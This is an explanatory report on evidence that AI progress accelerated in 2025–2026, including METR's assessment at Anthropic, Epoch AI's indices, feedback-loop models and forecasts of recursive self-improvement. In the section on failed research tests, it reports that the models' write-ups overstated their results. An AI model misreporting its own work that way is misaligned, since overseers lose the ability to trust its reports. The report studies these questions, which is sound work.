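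The stages fit into the equations above with one change. Let q be the number of times research labour doubles when efficiency doubles. The simple loop assumed that q was 1, but q can be higher if AI researchers also become cleverer. Growth then speeds up if

q × m × r > 1

If m is one half and r is 1, q would have to be above 2. A strong link can therefore make up for a weak one, so evidence about a single stage isn't enough to answer the question.

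Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to make a rough estimate of how close the loop is to the threshold. Across models, a doubling of effective compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. They put r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

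They then compared this with experience. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff had reported, the gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, because labour is only one part of research effort.

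This result may not hold. If r is 1.89, the highest central estimate for AI models, the threshold falls to about 8%, which 9% per point exceeds. The effect of each point may also be growing. At 9% per point, a fourfold gain would take about 13 more points to become the twelvefold gain that staff now report. If Claude gained fewer points than that in the meantime, each point now adds more labour than before, as Davidson believes. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to rise, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

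### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His September 2026 estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures imply that less than a doubling in strength would be enough.

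Differences like this can come largely from the estimate of how much AI helps. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If we use those figures instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain, each ECI point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The surveyed workers may be a poor guide to the staff of a leading laboratory, who have better models and more computing power. But both METR's and Anthropic's figures are people's own estimates, and nobody has measured the real gain well.

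Noah Smith, an economics blogger who had published Naam's essay, sums up Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns make each gain in ability less useful for speeding up research, that faster progress would require exponentially more money and chips, and that there is no sign yet of acceleration. Smith adds a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last.

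The point about acceleration was the first to come into doubt, because METR published its report on Anthropic less than six weeks later. Progress is getting more expensive, but as with computer chips, this is compatible with an r above 1. The rising cost matters more if the extra money has to be spent on chips, which AI labour cannot easily replace.

Naam's doubts about how much research AI can automate are harder to answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI will improve at AI research the way it did at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. He argues that AI improved so quickly at mathematics because it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research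 has checkable answers too.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers readers who doubted this. One of them, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model can learn to score well on a bad measure without becoming more useful. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that improvements found on one measure often carry over to others, as the Transformer did from translation to generating images.

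Wu's other doubt was about data, which people have to collect or create. A study of pre-training from 2019 to 2026, which Patel helped fund, found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating text. AI researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text is about, so Patel thinks AI could do it too.

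Patel's comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to checking results, because checking a proof takes little compute, while testing an idea for training large models may take thousands of chips for weeks. A model could practise on small experiments, but some of their results do not hold for large models. Patel's argument is therefore good evidence that AI will learn to do much of the research, but weaker evidence that it can do so without being limited by compute.

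There is also a risk that AI speeds up progress only on tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could speed up their own improvement while the broad ones lagged behind, for example because data on messier work stayed scarce. Patel, by contrast, expects that models good at AI research would fit as much general progress into a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

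### A speed-up that does not sustain itself

AI can make progress much faster without causing an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a "reproduction number", which is like the multiplication factor in Fermi's reactor but is measured from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1, and the number could pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

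Suppose that automating research triples the growth of software efficiency overnight, from a starting pace of 2.5-fold a year, but that each later doubling of efficiency slows growth by 19%. Growth returns to its old pace after about two and a half years. By then efficiency has risen 39-fold, which would have taken four years at the old pace. In the first months, people could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

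Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which such a "growth spurt" could end. First, AI may improve only some parts of the software. If two steps in training cost the same, making one a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost only by about half. Second, there may be little room left for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

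Both examples hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether software alone can sustain an acceleration, so they are not forecasts. If the supply of chips keeps growing, even a loop below the threshold can raise the growth rate permanently. Suppose r = 1 and m = one half, and the computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers grows 2.5-fold a year. Research labour is then proportional to efficiency times computing power, and efficiency eventually grows with the square of computing power, or about 6-fold a year. Before automation, with staff and chips both growing 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would also have grown 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency therefore ends up rising along a straight line twice as steep as before.

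This agrees with Davidson's view that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never started to accelerate on its own. He thinks society could not cope with even that speedup. Such a speedup would also surprise many forecasters. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of prediction.

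The feedback could still become self-sustaining through money, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software one. This loop would also make a self-sustaining acceleration harder to recognise, because chip purchases would speed up at the same time. The clearest sign of a software-driven explosion would be a growth rate that kept rising for several generations of models while computing power grew no faster than before. A single doubling of the pace, however large its effects, could be either a lasting speed-up or the start of an explosion.

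## Measurements of whether progress sped up in 2025 and 2026

METR's report that Anthropic's progress had doubled started an argument that mixes three claims: AI is improving faster than before, AI itself is causing the acceleration, and the acceleration will continue. By late 2026, the evidence was fairly good for the first claim, weaker for the second and mostly indirect for the third.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

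METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's staff could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

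METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and an analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, with general descriptions of what it had to leave out. Outsiders can therefore assess the benchmark result reasonably well, but they have to trust METR on most of the rest.

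METR disclosed some reasons for caution about its own position. It could lose future access to AI companies if it criticised the redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

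### How to estimate a change of slope

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unofficial notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe it as an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores on AECI and the public index are not directly comparable.

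To look for an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date T:

score = a + bt + d × max(0, t - T)

Here t is time in years and a is the score at the start. The last term is zero before T, so the score rises by b points a year until T and by b + d points a year after it. The acceleration is the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, (b + d)/b. If b is 15 and d is 13.5, the later slope is 28.5 points a year and the acceleration is 1.9.

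METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 was also 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the old pace. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The choice of T can matter a lot when few models come after it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated the slopes with breaks at two different models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. The second ratio depends almost entirely on one very good model.

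METR had a full year of data after the break, including data on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) In April, Mythos Preview was almost six points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. But with the unreleased models included, a single jump no longer fits the data, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

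Two straight lines can show that the pace changed, but not that it is still rising.

### Why the estimate falls to 1.4 with other developers included

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The acceleration is the new pace divided by the old, so a different estimate of the old pace can explain the whole difference. For example, if the index now rises 28 points a year, an old pace of 15 points a year gives a ratio of about 1.9, and an old pace of 20 gives 1.4.

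METR offered two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other companies' scores would then have exaggerated how fast AI was improving before the break, and 1.9 would be the better estimate. The published data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

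A third possibility is that Anthropic really did speed up more than the industry. A company can improve faster than its competitors for a while by adopting methods they have already found, or by using AI better. The 1.9 would then be correct for Anthropic but too high for AI as a whole.

Combined figures can also show an acceleration when no individual company has sped up. Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company sped up. This cannot explain METR's result for a single company, but it is a reason to check individual developers before concluding that the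 whole field has accelerated.

### Epoch AI's public index

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its public index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record.

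These scores are above the trend. Epoch AI sets its scale so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 168 by November 2026, so the actual record is five or six months ahead. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose about 19 points a year, 1.4 times the trend. This matches METR's estimate for all developers, but the match may be partly luck. The 19-point rate is based on only two models, the second of which set a new record, and the 14-point trend already covers most of the same period.

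In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more careful test, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

Ge and colleagues had judged each curve by how well it matched the data it was fitted to. Epoch AI instead fitted each curve only to earlier models, used it to predict the results of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Following random bumps in the data doesn't improve a flexible curve's score on this test, because the bumps don't help predict later models' results.

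Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the study could not show whether the pace had risen once or was still rising.

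METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes much of the speed-up from reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. If both studies are right, Anthropic's progress sped up again about a year after reasoning models arrived. People developed reasoning training, so the earlier speed-up is not evidence that AI was improving itself, though the later one might be.

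In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, about the same as early in the year, so time horizons show no sign of a further speed-up during 2026.

Nearly all these measures use tasks with clear answers, and good scores on them do not guarantee useful work. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Newsroom America reported that models did even worse on tasks requiring judgement, such as designing evaluations for METR's own researchers. Progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up by between 1.4 and 2 times, at least at Anthropic, but there is much less evidence about other work.

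### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not publish separate figures for each stage of training a model. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

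According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work can also rise without a matching rise in progress, for example if researchers use it to run many small experiments they would otherwise have skipped. But such a large increase in six months is hard to dismiss.

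The acceleration began around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, so research led by Claude cannot have started it. AI that only helped people write code might have contributed, and METR thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. If METR is right about both periods, AI became the main cause of an acceleration that had begun partly for other reasons.

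In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks that its researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that the agents were useful even though they couldn't complete more than half of these longer tasks on their own.

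The amount of code that programmers produce is a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in the company's engineers' daily code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) inferred only a twofold gain from that rise, and even for that he had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

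Surveys have problems too. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had made it 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gives some tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are this large. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Better tools may well have reversed that result since, but people may be no better at judging how AI affects their own work.

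METR had already rejected survey evidence that pointed the other way. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but objected that the survey was too small, asked overly coarse questions and counted a missing answer as a "no". It added that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it, a possibility the report had left out.

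### A threshold at twice the old pace

Whether progress has doubled in speed has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report as evidence that it already had.

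In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

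None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If a policy depends on the difference, a company has an incentive to choose the estimate that suits it. But its incentives can conflict. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR did its work while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that progress is fast.

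Anthropic has a separate early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

### Research tests that AI models failed

AI does badly when left to do research alone, which may seem odd if it is now speeding up research so much. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

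In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests are good evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers in the summer of 2026. They do not conflict with METR's finding, because METR also found that AI was not yet making its most important contributions alone. Suppose a project takes a person one day to plan, eight days to program and one day to interpret the results. AI that does the programming eight times faster cuts the project from ten days to three, even if it cannot plan or interpret anything. Kirgis and colleagues' agents roughly fit this example, since they could do the engineering but failed at the rest.

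Two test questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers who judged the answers knew the subject well but may have preferred their own approach. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. This problem will recur, because any method that people publish soon becomes part of the next models' training data.

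The failures matter more for whether the acceleration continues. In the example, even instant programming would only shorten the project from three days to two. Further gains would have to come from planning and interpretation, which these models did badly.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In November, Naam used his comparison of METR's chart with real tasks at OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known forecasts were badly wrong. Comparing the same models at an 80% success rate, he had found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. The gaps grew when he extrapolated METR's chart to the best model of any company on 1 September, which gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By his comparison, *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI research is automated during 2027, was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

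Naam replied to three objections in an addendum: that the ECI may be a poor basis for such extrapolations, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Employees do sometimes ask for things that no model could do, because a file is missing or the request rests on a mistake. If this is true of 15% of tasks, a model has to solve 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's tasks, the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about a fifth of the 50% length, and the 94% length would be about a twenty-fifth of it. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured length five times shorter, which would explain a substantial part of a 33-fold gap but leave most of a 133-fold one unexplained.

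We can also infer little about acceleration from the size of the gap. If the real tasks AI can do are always 33 times shorter than the test tasks it can do, both lengths double at the same pace. Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did is more relevant, but OpenAI's other figures suggest rapid growth. If success falls off with length as it does on METR's tasks, a rise in success from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours would mean models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long with the same reliability. Over the seven months from March to October, that length would have doubled about every four months, which is close to METR's estimate.

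Both findings could be right if models improved at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The findings also cover different periods. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, so his comparison cannot refute METR's finding about that company. He blames Anthropic for the missing data and says it should publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

His criticism is much stronger against forecasts based on reading METR's horizons as the length of ordinary jobs AI can reliably do than against the claim that AI is improving faster than it was.

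### Counting discoveries

If AI has sped up research, the rate of discovery should eventually rise. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for such a rise in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Unlike surveys and benchmarks, these records measure what research produces.

Counts of discoveries are an imperfect measure of progress because they also depend on how many people are looking and how quickly they publish, and because AI companies keep some of their best findings secret. A study from August also predates OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Those results would make any acceleration in mathematics look larger, but they are only indirect evidence about the pace of AI research. Of the three subjects, algorithms are the closest to the work that improves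 AI.

Another entry in METR's *Notes* uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. For each improvement, METR classified the contributions of people and of AI agents. This separates the two directly, and outsiders can repeat the analysis, whereas they cannot check METR's 80% figure for Anthropic. But methods that help a small model do not always help a large one.

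### How forecasters read the same evidence

Many forecasters expected AI to arrive sooner after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose earlier estimates of METR's trend were among the shorter ones, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because he thought the companies' statements had already suggested about the same result. He considers the situation grim and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

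Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-complete automation by the end of that year is plausible. The data start near zero and cover only a short period, so the forecast depends on which curve is fitted. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches half of the work in about February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-curve through the same two points reaches half in October 2026, but the last few tasks may be harder to automate than the curve implies.

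The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Such a system could do the work of the best human AI researchers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In late 2025 the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he expected human-level AI around 2030. The new forecast is close to the original scenario again. The forecasts moved by several years in each direction within about 18 months, which shows how strongly they depend on the latest data.

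These forecasts are not independent, because Cotra, Mowshowitz and Todd all relied on figures from Anthropic, and Cotra works at METR. If AECI overstates Anthropic's progress, or if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, most of the forecasts would have to shift to later dates.

METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until other parts of the work speed up. Davidson thinks AI research will soon be fully automated, but he is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating after that.

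Another year of data should help show whether the acceleration lasts. Between October 2026 and October 2027, AECI will rise by about 15 points if the acceleration was temporary, about 28 if Anthropic's pace stays at about twice the old one, and about 57 if the pace doubles again. These outcomes are far enough apart to distinguish even with imperfect benchmarks, provided that Anthropic keeps adding harder ones. METR reports that scores on the company's present benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.
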